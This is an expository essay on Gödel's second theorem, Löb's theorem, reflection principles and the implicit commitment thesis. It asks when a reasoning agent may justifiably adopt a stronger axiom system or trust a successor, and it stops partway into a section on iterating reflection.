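# When an agent may justifiably adopt beliefs stronger than it can prove

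## Why a theory cannot vouch for itself

In mathematical logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Kurt Gödel announced in 1931 that no consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Mathematicians still accept such theories, usually as true as well as consistent, and they sometimes add an axiom that their earlier theory could not prove. Philosophers of mathematics ask what justifies that step. Researchers who study artificial agents ask a closely related question about a machine that reasons from axioms and might change them.

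Suppose an agent reasons only in a theory T and is offered a stronger theory T′, which proves everything T proves and also some things T leaves open, including T's consistency. Or suppose the agent could hand its work to a successor that reasons in T′, either an agent it builds or one it turns itself into. With T′ the agent could settle more questions and justify more actions. But if T′ proves something false, the agent will act on a falsehood, and it can check T′ only by reasoning in T. A proof in T that T′ is consistent would also show that T is consistent, because any contradiction that follows from T also follows from T′. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof. So any justification for the change has to come from something other than a proof in T.

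### Theories, proofs, consistency and soundness

Logicians require that an algorithm can recognise the axioms of a theory. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check any purported proof. "T proves φ" means only that such a list, ending in φ, exists for a theory T. The standard example of a theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has simple axioms about addition and multiplication, plus one induction axiom for each property that its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with choice, or ZFC, is much stronger and is the usual foundation for mathematics.

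A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true. For arithmetic, "true" means true of the ordinary whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sound theory is consistent, because an inconsistent one would prove false statements such as 0 = 1, but a consistent theory need not be sound.

By ordinary mathematical standards, PA is both sound and consistent. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow, 2018) explains that ZFC proves that the set of whole numbers exists and satisfies every axiom of PA. No contradiction can follow from axioms that hold of an actual structure. Still, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky lectured in 2010 on the possibility that PA is inconsistent. About a year later, Edward Nelson announced an inconsistency in a small fragment of PA, then withdrew the claim when Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao found an error. *Soundness does not come for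 free (if at all)* (2023) describes the usual assumption that PA is sound as "something like an article of faith". Nobody disputes that the ZFC proof is correct, but people disagree about how much it should reassure someone who doubts PA, because that person has little reason to be surer of a theory that assumes far more.

### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's method was to give every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers. Write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in T". Let ⊥ be a fixed falsehood such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T is then the sentence ¬□⊥, usually written Con(T). Three facts about □ do nearly all the work:

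- **P1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **P2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **P3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because a proof is a finite object, and even weak arithmetic can verify that a given finite object is a proof. P2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ yields a proof of ψ. P3 is P1 proved inside T, which takes some pages of routine work. By Gödel's second theorem, if T is consistent and includes PA, then T does not prove Con(T).

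Chow points out that a proof of PA's consistency need not come from a stronger theory, though people often take the theorem to imply this and conclude that every such proof begs the question. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a weak, widely trusted fragment of arithmetic plus one principle that PA does not prove. The combination is neither weaker nor stronger than PA. The principle concerns ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after every whole number, followed by ω + 1 and eventually by ω², ω^ω and towers of ω of every finite height. The limit of these towers is called ε₀. Gentzen assumed that no sequence of ordinals below ε₀ can descend forever, at least if a simple computation generates it. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014) describes how he attached an ordinal to each PA proof and showed how to turn any proof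 of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating that would give an endless descent, which the principle rules out. A doubter can therefore examine one principle by itself, which the ZFC proof does not allow, but still needs some reason to accept it.

The theorem also takes away less than it may seem to. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency, so even if T did prove Con(T), that would be no evidence that T is consistent, as both Chow and the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* observe. It matters more to the agent that T cannot prove the consistency of any theory that includes T.

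### Three reflection principles

Consistency is the least that anyone would want from a theory. A reflection principle goes further and states that whatever T proves is true. Logicians have three main ways of writing this down, which Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, and Horsten, in *Reflection in the Mathematical Sciences*, both set out:

- **Local reflection:** □φ → φ, with one axiom for each sentence φ. If T proves φ, then φ.
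- **Uniform reflection:** ∀x (□φ(ẋ) → φ(x)), with one axiom for each formula φ(x). For every number x, if T proves that x has the property φ, then x has it. (The dot marks the place where the numeral for x goes into the formula.)
- **Global reflection:** ∀x (Sentence(x) ∧ Provable(x) → True(x)), which is a single axiom. Every sentence that T proves is true.

Con(T) is a special case of local reflection, because substituting ⊥ for φ gives □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥. Global reflection comes closest to the plain idea of soundness, but it needs "True" as a new primitive with its own axioms, because Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Halbach stresses that the strength of the principle depends heavily on which axioms those are.

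Horsten collects the results on how the principles compare. Adding Con(PA) to PA gives a weaker theory than adding local reflection, which gives a weaker theory than adding uniform reflection. Global reflection, with the usual axioms that fix the truth of a compound sentence by the truth of its parts, is stronger still. It proves exactly the same arithmetical sentences as adding uniform reflection for PA, then uniform reflection for the resulting theory, and so on through every finite stage. Łełyk (2021), in *Metamathematics of the Global Reflection Principle*, lists Con(T) and all three reflection principles as ways to express that a theory T is trustworthy. An agent wondering whether it trusts T could therefore mean at least four different things.

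### Löb's theorem

One might hope that T at least proves local reflection for itself. Martin Löb showed in 1955 how completely that hope fails:

**If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which can be constructed with a standard result called the diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that the language can express, the lemma gives a sentence S that T proves is equivalent to "the code of S has that property". Here the property is "if T proves the sentence with this code, then φ". If T proves □φ → φ, then each line below is a theorem of T.

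1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), which is half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), from 2 by P1.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), from 3 by P2.
5. □S → (□□S → □φ), from 4 by P2.
6. □S → □□S, by P3.
7. □S → □φ, from 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the supposition.
9. □S → φ, from 7 and 8.
10. S, from 1 and 9.
11. □S, from 10 by P1.
12. φ, from 9 and 11.

*The Unprovability of Consistency* compares Löb's argument to Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces truth with provability, which turns the paradox into a theorem.

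Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves ¬□⊥. Then T proves the equivalent statement □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem, T proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

More generally, T proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, in which case the implication is redundant. An agent that reasons in T can act on a proof it already has, but it cannot prove in advance that every proof it or a successor reasoning in T might find will have a true conclusion. This limitation causes the Löbian obstacle, in which an agent that demands proof can certify only successors that reason in weaker theories.

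### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

Although T cannot show that T′ is sound, the agent needs more than a reason to think T′ consistent before adopting it. For example, assume that PA is consistent, and let U be PA plus the axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent".

U is consistent. If PA together with ¬Con(PA) led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), which would contradict Gödel's theorem. But the added axiom is false. U proves that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, yet for each particular number, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof. Any finite set of these theorems is consistent, so U cannot derive a contradiction from them. U also proves its own inconsistency, because it proves everything that PA proves.

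U would pass a test that looks only for contradictions. An agent that adopted U would be certain that a program searching PA's proofs for 0 = 1 will eventually finish, and it might wait forever for the result.

If a consistent theory that includes PA proves that no number has a property P, and a computation can check P, then that theorem is true. Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, recalls the standard fact that even very weak arithmetic proves every true statement of the form "there is a number with property P", since one can find the number and verify it. Any counterexample to the theorem would therefore be provable, and the theory would be inconsistent. Consistency does not give the same guarantee for a theorem that some number has P, such as "this program will finish" or "this plan will reach its goal at some point". An agent that knows only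 that T′ is consistent should therefore be wary of such theorems, even though they are the ones it would most like to plan with.

### Every case, but not all cases

The second example, by contrast, shows what an agent gains by trusting a theory it already uses. It concerns sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. To build one, you start with a whole number and write it as a sum of powers of 2. You write the exponents the same way, and their exponents too, until no figure larger than 2 is left. To get the next term, you change every 2 into a 3 and subtract 1. You then write the result in base 3 the same way, change every 3 into a 4, subtract 1, and continue with larger bases, stopping at 0.

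The sequence starting from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and reaches 0 only after about 7 × 10^121,210,694 steps. Larger starting numbers take far longer, but every sequence eventually reaches 0.

The proof runs a sequence of ordinals alongside the numbers. In each term, replace the current base by ω:

| Term | Written in its base | Ordinal |
|---|---|---|
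| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. So the ordinals decrease at every step, even while the numbers grow. Since ordinals cannot decrease forever, the sequence must reach 0.

PA cannot carry out this argument for all starting numbers at once. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved this in 1982, and Rathjen gives a more elementary proof. The general argument needs Gentzen's principle that there is no endless descent below ε₀, which PA does not prove because the principle implies Con(PA). Rathjen shows that one can slow down any descending sequence of the relevant kind until a Goodstein sequence keeps pace with it, so a PA proof that all Goodstein sequences end would give a PA proof of the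 principle.

G(m) stands for "the sequence starting from m ends". PA proves G(m) for each particular m, since one could in principle run the calculation and write it out as a proof, but it does not prove ∀m G(m). Uniform reflection can close this gap only if PA proves ∀m □G(ṁ), that is, proves *that* it has a proof of G(m) for every m. PA can't get this from the calculations, because whether they all finish is the question, but it can get it from a uniform recipe for writing proofs. The ordinals in the sequence from m stay below a tower of ω's whose height depends on m. For each fixed height, Gentzen showed how to prove in PA that a descent from below that tower ends, and writing out the proof for a given height is a routine procedure. Freund describes such recipes for the Paris–Harrington principle, a theorem about colourings that PA also proves only case by case, and the same reasoning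 covers Goodstein sequences. PA can verify that the recipe always works, so it proves ∀m □G(ṁ), and uniform reflection turns that into ∀m G(m).

Local reflection would not have done this directly, because it supplies □G(m) → G(m) for only one m at a time, and PA already proves each G(m). The uniform principle adds the step from "each case is provable" to "all cases hold", and Halbach notes that over PA the principle is equivalent to that step: ∀x □φ(ẋ) → ∀x φ(x).

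Even a cautious version of that step has the full strength of uniform reflection. Suppose an agent will not adopt uniform reflection as an axiom, but will adopt a rule that lets it conclude that all cases hold once it has proved that every case is provable. Horsten presents a theorem of Solomon Feferman's showing that this rule yields uniform reflection anyway. For any numbers x and y, T proves "if y codes a proof of φ(x), then φ(x)". If y does code such a proof, T proves φ(x). If y does not, T proves that it does not. The conditional follows in either case. This argument can be carried out within T, so T proves that every such conditional is provable, and the rule then gives uniform reflection. The corresponding rule for single sentences, which moves from a proof of □φ to φ, adds nothing to a sound theory.

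Accepting the Goodstein result requires less trust in PA than accepting full uniform reflection. *Some reflections on the relationship between logical incompleteness and concrete incompleteness* (2024) includes the theorem that, over PA, the 1-consistency of PA is equivalent to the statement that every Goodstein sequence ends when the bases grow by any rule from a large class of simple computable ones. PA is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that some number has a checkable property, some number does. 1-consistency is uniform reflection restricted to existence claims, and U lacks it.

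The same gap between proving each case and proving them all at once underlies a recent challenge to the usual reading of Gödel. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that PA does prove its own consistency, provided one understands consistency as David Hilbert did, as an endless series of statements: 0 does not code a proof of a contradiction, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on. His "selector proof" combines a computable procedure that produces a PA proof of each statement with a single PA proof that the procedure never fails. Artemov does not dispute Gödel's theorem, but concludes that a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying artificial intelligence has been removed.

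That conclusion seems too strong for the agent considered here. PA proves ∀x □(x does not code a proof of ⊥), and moving from there to Con(PA) takes uniform reflection, just as it did with Goodstein sequences. The same formula also has an easy proof. If x does not code a proof of ⊥, PA can check that. If x does code one, then PA proves everything, including that x does not. This argument would work even if PA were inconsistent. Artemov answers worries of this kind by saying that the assurance comes from the informal mathematical proof, and that formalising it in PA only certifies that it used nothing beyond PA. That is a fair answer, but it means the assurance still depends on someone's understanding of the proof. The method also fails for PA + Con(PA), the most obvious stronger theory to offer an agent that reasons in PA. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noted independently that PA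 cannot prove the consistency of this theory even in Artemov's sense. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (2025) reports this limit, and adds that PA can prove the consistency, in that sense, of infinitely many other sound theories stronger than itself.

### Believing, accepting and trusting

An agent can "adopt" a theory in several senses, and may be entitled to do so in one sense but not another. Horsten discusses the main ones, including belief and acceptance as the philosopher Jonathan Cohen defines them. To believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true, while to accept it is to have a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that a client is innocent without believing it. People can choose what to accept in this sense, but mostly cannot choose what to believe.

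One can also accept a theory without believing all of it. Bas van Fraassen holds that one may accept a scientific theory while believing only that it gets the observable facts right. In mathematics, Torkel Franzén distinguished accepting a theory as consistent from accepting it as sound. Someone who thinks PA is consistent can accept the theory U as consistent, and rely on it when it proves that no number has some checkable property, but should not accept it as sound. Halbach uses "acceptance" in a fuller sense, which means using a theory and being willing to call its theorems true without qualification. It is disputed whether accepting a theory in this sense already carries an implicit commitment to reflection principles.

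Horsten, drawing on Robert Audi, holds that trust is in the first place reliance on a source, and that it need not involve any belief about that source. A small child relies on her eyes before she has the concept of an eye or of truth. Trust can also be careless. Horsten imagines a woman who leaves for a day out without her sunscreen, never having asked herself whether she will burn. When a friend raises the question, she thinks about it and concludes that she will. She did trust, but without warrant, which is whatever makes a belief or an act of trust epistemically permissible.

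In a machine, the three could be built separately. A designer might give an agent high confidence in a statement, let its planner use the statement as a premise, or have the agent carry out whatever another program recommends. The last is closest to trusting a successor, and it does not require the agent to have any opinion about the successor's axioms.

### Three kinds of justification

If proof in T cannot justify moving to T′, three other kinds of justification might. *Intrinsic justification* is support for an axiom from the concept it describes. Induction, for instance, seems to follow from the concept of a whole number as something one reaches from 0 by repeatedly adding 1. *Consequence-based justification*, which set theorists call extrinsic, is evidence from an axiom's consequences that the axiom is true, as when a new axiom implies many statements that people can check by other means,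 and all of them prove correct. *Pragmatic justification* is a reason to rely on a belief or method because one's aims require it, not because evidence shows it to be true. For example, someone who cannot finish any long calculation without relying on memory has a pragmatic reason to rely on it.

Writers often conflate the last two because both concern what an axiom does for the people who use it, and both can be called "fruitful". But they support different conclusions. If an axiom correctly predicts the results of independent calculations, that is evidence of its truth for everybody, including people with no use for the axiom. If it merely shortens proofs or allows a project to continue, that is a reason only for those who care about the project, and a false axiom might serve them equally well. An inconsistent theory shortens proofs more than any other, since every sentence has a proof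 of a few lines in it. An agent that adopts T′ only because its goals are out of reach without it may have a good reason to use T′, but it does not yet have a reason to expect that what T′ proves is true.

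## Whether accepting a theory commits one to more than it proves

Suppose someone uses PA every day and calls its theorems true, but will not say whether PA is consistent. Many logicians find this position odd or even incoherent, and conclude that the person is already committed to PA's consistency without noticing. Walter Dean named this idea the implicit commitment thesis. In his formulation, anyone who accepts the axioms of a theory T is also committed to further statements that T's language can express but T does not prove. The usual candidates are Con(T) and the reflection principles for T. If the thesis is right, an agent that accepts T needs no new evidence to adopt at least one stronger theory, T plus a reflection principle for T.

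*Reflecting on believability* (Głowacki and Łełyk, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "committed". On Dean's reading, whoever accepts a theory T is obliged to accept further statements, such as that T is sound. On a weaker reading, they are merely entitled to accept those statements, or justified in doing so. In *On Reflection*, Horsten (2021) defends a claim of the weaker kind, that people can reach a warranted belief in the consistency of a theory they already accept by reflecting on it, without having justified that belief. An agent can adopt a stronger theory if it is merely entitled to, but it can criticise another agent for not doing so only if that agent is obliged to.

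Łełyk and Nicolai (2022), in *A theory of implicit commitment*, trace the idea to Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman. In 1939 Turing proposed extending a theory with statements that one can see are correct but that, by Gödel's theorem, the theory does not prove. Feferman argued in 1962 that a reflection principle differs from an arbitrary new axiom because it expresses trust in the axioms one already has. In a 1991 passage that Halbach quotes, Feferman described ever larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory".

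### An argument that goes through truth

The most natural argument for the thesis has five steps.

1. You are justified in believing the axioms of T.
2. So you are justified in believing that all the axioms of T are true.
3. Each rule of inference leads from truths only to truths.
4. By induction on the length of proofs, everything that T proves is true.
5. If "φ" is true, then φ. So if T proves φ, then φ.

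Line 5 is local reflection. The reasoning uses several things that T does not supply. PA, for example, has infinitely many axioms, and believing each of them differs from believing the single statement that all of them are true. That statement requires a truth predicate, which the language of arithmetic lacks. Line 4 also uses induction on the property "every theorem with a proof of n lines is true", but PA has induction axioms only for properties that its language can express.

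PA can be extended with a truth predicate and axioms that fix the truth of a compound sentence by the truth of its parts. Without new induction axioms, the extended theory proves no new arithmetical sentences. Few people would question the further claim that every sentence provable by pure logic is true, which is the argument's conclusion for a theory with no axioms. But Cezary Cieśliński showed in 2010 that adding this claim to the theory makes it possible to prove that everything PA proves is true, and therefore that PA is consistent.

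*In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (Brauer 2022) concludes that the argument does not really support the thesis. Once someone has a strong enough theory of truth, the reflection principle follows by ordinary proof from T plus that theory, so the commitment is explicit. The theory of truth is then what needs justifying. Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is a delusion. On his account, people who accept a system quickly assume a structure that satisfies it, or a theory of truth for it, piece together an informal proof of soundness, and then forget the assumption they added.

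Even someone with all the resources the argument needs may gain little from it. A person who seriously doubts that T is consistent should already doubt line 1, since the axioms of an inconsistent theory cannot all be true. A valid argument can fail to give its conclusion new support if having warrant for the premises requires already having warrant for the conclusion. Philosophers call this transmission failure. Zicchetti (2023), in *Soundness Arguments for Consistency and Transmission Failure*, notes that almost everyone accepts arguments from soundness to consistency as valid, while intuitions differ about whether they can improve anyone's epistemic position. At most, then, the argument would show an agent with no doubts about T what else it may believe, and would do little for an agent that was unsure of T to begin with.

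### Reasons that support a theory and nothing beyond it

Dean rejects the implicit commitment thesis in its general form. He calls a theory *epistemically stable* if there is a coherent reason for accepting it that does not oblige anyone to accept a statement its axioms do not prove. Colclough (2024) observes in *Components of arithmetic theory acceptance* that this is very close to a direct denial of the thesis. A single convincing example of a stable theory would therefore refute the thesis, and Dean offers two examples.

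The first is finitism, as William Tait analysed it in 1981. Tait's finitist understands a whole number as the form of a finite sequence, and understands what it is to extend a sequence by one more item and to repeat an operation. Tait argues that this understanding yields exactly the primitive recursive functions, such as addition and multiplication. One defines such a function by giving its value at 0 and a way to compute each later value from the one before. He also argues that the theorems a finitist can accept are exactly those of primitive recursive arithmetic, or PRA, a theory much weaker than PA. If he is right, the finitist's reasons support all of PRA but not the claim that PRA is consistent.

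Daniel Isaacson's account of PA is the other example. Isaacson holds that PA captures the truths that people can perceive directly from their grasp of the structure of the whole numbers. He does not deny that Con(PA) or Goodstein's theorem is true, but he argues that seeing their truth requires concepts from outside arithmetic, such as provability in a formal system or infinite ordinals. Someone could therefore accept PA for Isaacson's reasons and need other reasons to believe anything PA does not prove.

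Dean's worry is clearer when the reflection principle is a large step beyond the theory. Elementary arithmetic, or EA, has axioms for addition, multiplication and powers of 2, with induction only for properties that a bounded search can check. Georg Kreisel showed that EA together with uniform reflection for EA is the same theory as PA. Suppose someone trusts EA because its computations are concrete, but doubts that induction holds for every property the language can express. Under the implicit commitment thesis, accepting EA would commit them to the induction principle they doubt.

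Brauer replies to the two examples separately. Tait's finitist accepts each axiom of PRA when presented with it, but has no general concept of a function, and so cannot formulate the claim that definition by primitive recursion always works. Only an outsider can see that the axioms the finitist accepts together make up PRA. Brauer therefore limits the thesis to people who accept a theory through a description of its axioms that they understand. This limit is reasonable because nobody can survey an infinite set of axioms without a finite description of it.

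Brauer concedes more to Isaacson. A very clever animal might grasp the axioms of PA and reason with them, yet have no general concept of a proof. It would not be committed to a reflection principle, because it could not understand one. So Brauer's final version applies only to those who have that concept. Isaacson's follower could answer that this concedes most of Dean's point, since the warrant for reflection then comes from accepting PA and understanding proof, not from accepting PA alone. The difference may matter little for an agent that reasons by running a proof checker and can inspect its own code, because it has a finite description of its axioms and can learn from the checker what a proof is.

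### From certainty to local reflection

Brauer also has a positive argument, which avoids the concept of truth. A statement has *mathematical certainty* for someone who has no mathematical grounds for doubting it. Such grounds include the small error rate of a probabilistic test for prime numbers, so passing the test does not make it certain that a number is prime, but they exclude philosophical worries about whether numbers exist. Brauer's example of a certain theory is Robinson arithmetic, a theory with a few simple axioms about addition, multiplication and order. It has no induction axioms, but Gödel's theorems still apply to it.

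Let A stand for the axioms of T, and write C(ψ) for "ψ is mathematically certain". The argument has two premises:

- C(it is not the case that A holds, T proves φ, and φ fails).
- If C(ψ → θ) and C(ψ), then C(θ).

By the first premise, it is certain that if A holds, then □φ → φ. By the second, if A is certain, so is □φ → φ, which is local reflection for T. Brauer stresses that the agent need not be able to give this argument. The argument is about how reasons for doubt are related, in that any reason to doubt that T's theorems hold would also be a reason to doubt T's axioms.

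Löb's theorem shows where the extra strength comes in. Suppose T has finitely many axioms and enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply, and let A be the conjunction of those axioms. T proves A. If T also proved that A implies □φ → φ, it would prove □φ → φ, and therefore φ. So unless T already proves φ, the first premise attributes certainty to something T does not prove. The premise is hard to fault, since it amounts to saying that logic does not lead from true axioms to false conclusions. But anyone who relies on it relies on an understanding of logic and proof, not on T alone.

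The argument implies that if T is certain, so is T plus local reflection for T, and so is the result of adding local reflection for that theory in turn. It also implies that nobody can be certain that a given algorithmic list of axioms yields exactly the mathematically certain sentences. If someone were certain of that, the list's consistency would also be certain, but the axioms would not prove it.

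But the argument covers only local reflection, which is not enough for the step from "PA proves each case" to "all cases hold". It also requires mathematical certainty, which few people would claim for the stronger axioms of set theory, where an agent would most like to use it. Brauer reports a referee's observation that, under the analogous principle for ordinary justification, no one could be justified in believing an inconsistent theory. That seems too strong, since Gottlob Frege had respectable reasons for the axioms in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction. Someone who wants a reflection principle for the stronger axioms of set theory will have to find another argument.

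### A smaller commitment

Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, propose a compromise that divides the commitments of accepting a theory T into a fixed part and a variable part. The fixed part, which they call the *semantic core*, consists of axioms for the truth of compound sentences and the statement that all the axioms of T are true. Everyone who accepts T takes on this part. The variable part depends on why one accepts T, and may or may not include reflection principles.

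With the usual axioms of PA, the semantic core proves no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. Someone who follows Isaacson can therefore accept the core and still hold that PA contains all purely arithmetical truth. Colclough describes the compromise as weakening both sides. The thesis now allows commitments in a richer language than T's own, and stability rules out only new commitments in T's language, so both can be true of the same theory. An agent gains little from the compromise, though, because it may now call its axioms true but still cannot answer any arithmetical question that was open to it before.

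Łełyk and Nicolai object that the strength of the core depends on how one lists the axioms. PA is the same theory as EA plus uniform reflection for EA, so one could list its axioms that way. Every sentence "if EA proves φ, then φ" is then an axiom or follows trivially from one. The core includes the statement that all the axioms are true, and with the truth axioms one can conclude that everything EA proves is true. In particular, everything provable by pure logic is true, and by Cieśliński's theorem so is everything PA proves. The modest core now implies global reflection for PA, though PA's theorems are the same under either list.

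Nicolai and Piazza avoid this result by limiting their proposal to theories whose axioms come from a scheme, such as "induction holds for every property in the language". The list based on reflection does not have that form. But it is strange for two lists of axioms to carry different commitments if they have the same theorems and a simple computation turns proofs from one into proofs from the other. Łełyk and Nicolai state as a principle that such lists carry the same commitments.

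### Uniform reflection from two modest principles

Their theory concerns the commitments of someone who justifiably believes T, where T includes EA. It makes two assumptions:

- **Invariance.** Suppose that a simple computation turns every proof in a theory R into a proof of the same sentence in T, and that EA proves this. Then whoever believes T has all the commitments of someone who believes R.
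- **Axiomatic reflection.** Suppose that EA proves "for every number x, φ(x) is an axiom of T". Then ∀x φ(x) is among the commitments of someone who believes T.

The idea behind invariance is that if you can mechanically replace R's proofs with T's, R contains nothing you did not already have. Axiomatic reflection concerns only the axioms on a list, not theorems in general. An algorithm can check whether a sentence is on the list, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence has a proof.

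Łełyk and Nicolai derive uniform reflection from these assumptions. For any formula φ(x), let θ(y, x) be the sentence "if y codes a proof of φ(x) in T, then φ(x)".

1. T proves θ(y, x) for every y and x, whether or not y codes such a proof. Feferman's argument by cases shows this, and EA is strong enough to carry it out.
2. Form a new theory R by taking the axioms of EA and adding every sentence θ(y, x) as an axiom.
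3. Any proof in R becomes a proof in T if one replaces each of the new axioms with its proof from step 1. By invariance, whoever believes T has all the commitments that go with R.
4. EA proves that every θ(y, x) is an axiom of R, because R's definition puts it there. By axiomatic reflection, ∀y ∀x θ(y, x) is a commitment that goes with R.
5. So it is also a commitment of whoever believes T. It means that for every x, if some y codes a proof of φ(x) in T, then φ(x). That is uniform reflection for φ.

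Neither assumption requires much by itself. If a theory's commitments are just its theorems, invariance holds. If they are the general statements whose instances EA proves to be axioms, axiomatic reflection holds, and for the usual axioms of PA this adds nothing. The assumptions require commitments beyond T only when combined, and these need not go beyond T plus uniform reflection, because that theory already satisfies both principles.

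It matters that axiomatic reflection requires EA to prove the general statement that φ(n) is an axiom for every n. Suppose it were enough for EA to prove this for each particular n, and suppose we add to PA's axioms the sentence "no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZFC" for every n for which it is true. PA can already prove each of these sentences by calculation, so adding them doesn't change what it proves. If ZFC is consistent, EA can verify for each n that the corresponding sentence is on the list. The looser principle would then commit anyone who accepts PA to the consistency of ZFC, which is absurd, because a person can accept arithmetic without having a view on set theory. The stricter principle avoids this result because EA cannot prove that the list contains the sentence for *every* n.

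Łełyk and Nicolai argue that each step of the derivation preserves justified belief, so someone justified in believing T is also justified in believing uniform reflection for T, not merely entitled to it. If they are right, and if accepting a theory includes knowing what its axioms are, then no theory is epistemically stable in Dean's sense. They think Dean could avoid this conclusion only by speaking of working in a theory without believing it as a whole, as Tait's finitist does.

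The derivation is not in doubt, but it is less clear that justification survives the fourth step. Axiomatic reflection seems safe for the usual short list of axioms, chosen for good reasons. The extra axioms of R are instead included because each is provable in T, and T cannot prove that all of them hold together. Part of the case for axiomatic reflection is that it adds nothing new on its own, but this is no longer true once invariance lets us rewrite the list. Someone who doubts uniform reflection can treat the derivation as a reason to doubt one of the two principles. The result still narrows the dispute, because the doubter now has to say which principle fails.

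The derivation also does not separate good theories from bad ones. It works just as well for PA plus the false axiom ¬Con(PA), where the resulting commitments are contradictory. Łełyk and Nicolai accept this consequence. The principles pass on whatever warrant an agent has for T, so an agent that was wrong to believe T will be wrong about the reflection principle too.

### Reasons that are normally good enough

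Cieśliński's own approach starts from a weaker kind of acceptance. To accept T, on his account, is to believe that for every theorem of T there is a reason to believe it that is normally good enough. He calls a sentence *believable* if there is such a reason. A believable sentence need not be true, and one may still reject it on independent grounds. His theory of believability comes down to four rules:

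- Everything that T proves is believable.
- If φ and φ → ψ are believable, so is ψ.
- If the theory of believability itself proves φ, then φ is believable.
- If it proves that φ(x) is believable for every number x, then ∀x φ(x) is believable.

Consistency follows in a few lines. PA proves that for every x, there is a PA proof that x does not code a contradiction in PA. So for every x, it is believable that x does not code one. By the last rule, it is believable that no number does, which is Con(PA). Cieśliński showed that the believable sentences also include uniform reflection for T, uniform reflection for the resulting theory, and so on through every finite stage.

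The derivation of Con(PA) would still work if PA were inconsistent, as would the easy proof that counted against Artemov's reading of self-verification. Both 0 = 1 and its negation would then be believable. Cieśliński's definition allows for this, because a better reason on the other side can outweigh a normally good one. But an agent should not conclude that a statement is true just because it is believable. An agent that accepts Con(PA) on these grounds should be ready to give it up if a contradiction is found in PA.

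Łełyk and Nicolai question the third rule. Someone who accepts T has reason to trust proofs in T, but the rule also covers proofs in the theory of believability, which accepting T does not seem to support. If one may apply the rule only once, and only to consequences of T, the believable sentences in T's language are just the theorems of T, at least when T proves no false claim that some number has a checkable property. So the new commitments depend on trusting proofs in the theory of believability as well as T.

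Głowacki and Łełyk are more favourable. They compare believability with its main competitors and argue that the formal results support it. But they also find that it does not do everything Cieśliński wanted. He had hoped to defend the view that truth is a "light" notion, which brings no substantial knowledge of its own. Critics of that view argue that a light notion should not let people prove new facts about other subjects, and Głowacki and Łełyk find that a generalised form of this criticism applies to the theory of believability.

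### Theories that people only use

In all these arguments, the person believes the axioms of T, or at least treats them as reasons for belief. But people also use theories they do not believe, as an engineer may calculate with a model known to be false in some respects. In *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance*, Castaldo and Głowacki (2024) argue that, under reasonable assumptions, this kind of use also carries commitments, though weaker ones than those of accepting the theory as a foundation.

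The facts about consistency suggest why the commitments should be weaker. An agent that uses T only to prove that no number has some checkable property, for instance that a certain program never crashes, must assume Con(T) but not uniform reflection. If it starts relying on T for claims that a program will eventually finish, it must assume more. Here the commitment follows from how the agent uses T's theorems, and it may be purely practical. Brauer makes this point about acceptance in general. He argues that relying on T would be senseless if T were inconsistent, but that this shows only that the practice presupposes consistency, not that there is any evidence for it. He adds that even this presupposition may be slightly too strong, since a theory whose shortest contradiction is too long for anyone to write down could serve its users perfectly well.

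### Repeating the step

If accepting a theory warrants adding a reflection principle for it, then accepting the resulting theory should warrant adding one for that theory too. Let T₀ be the starting theory, and let each T_{n+1} be T_n plus uniform reflection for T_n. T_ω combines all the finite stages. Adding uniform reflection for T_ω gives T_{ω+1}, and one can continue through the infinite ordinals.

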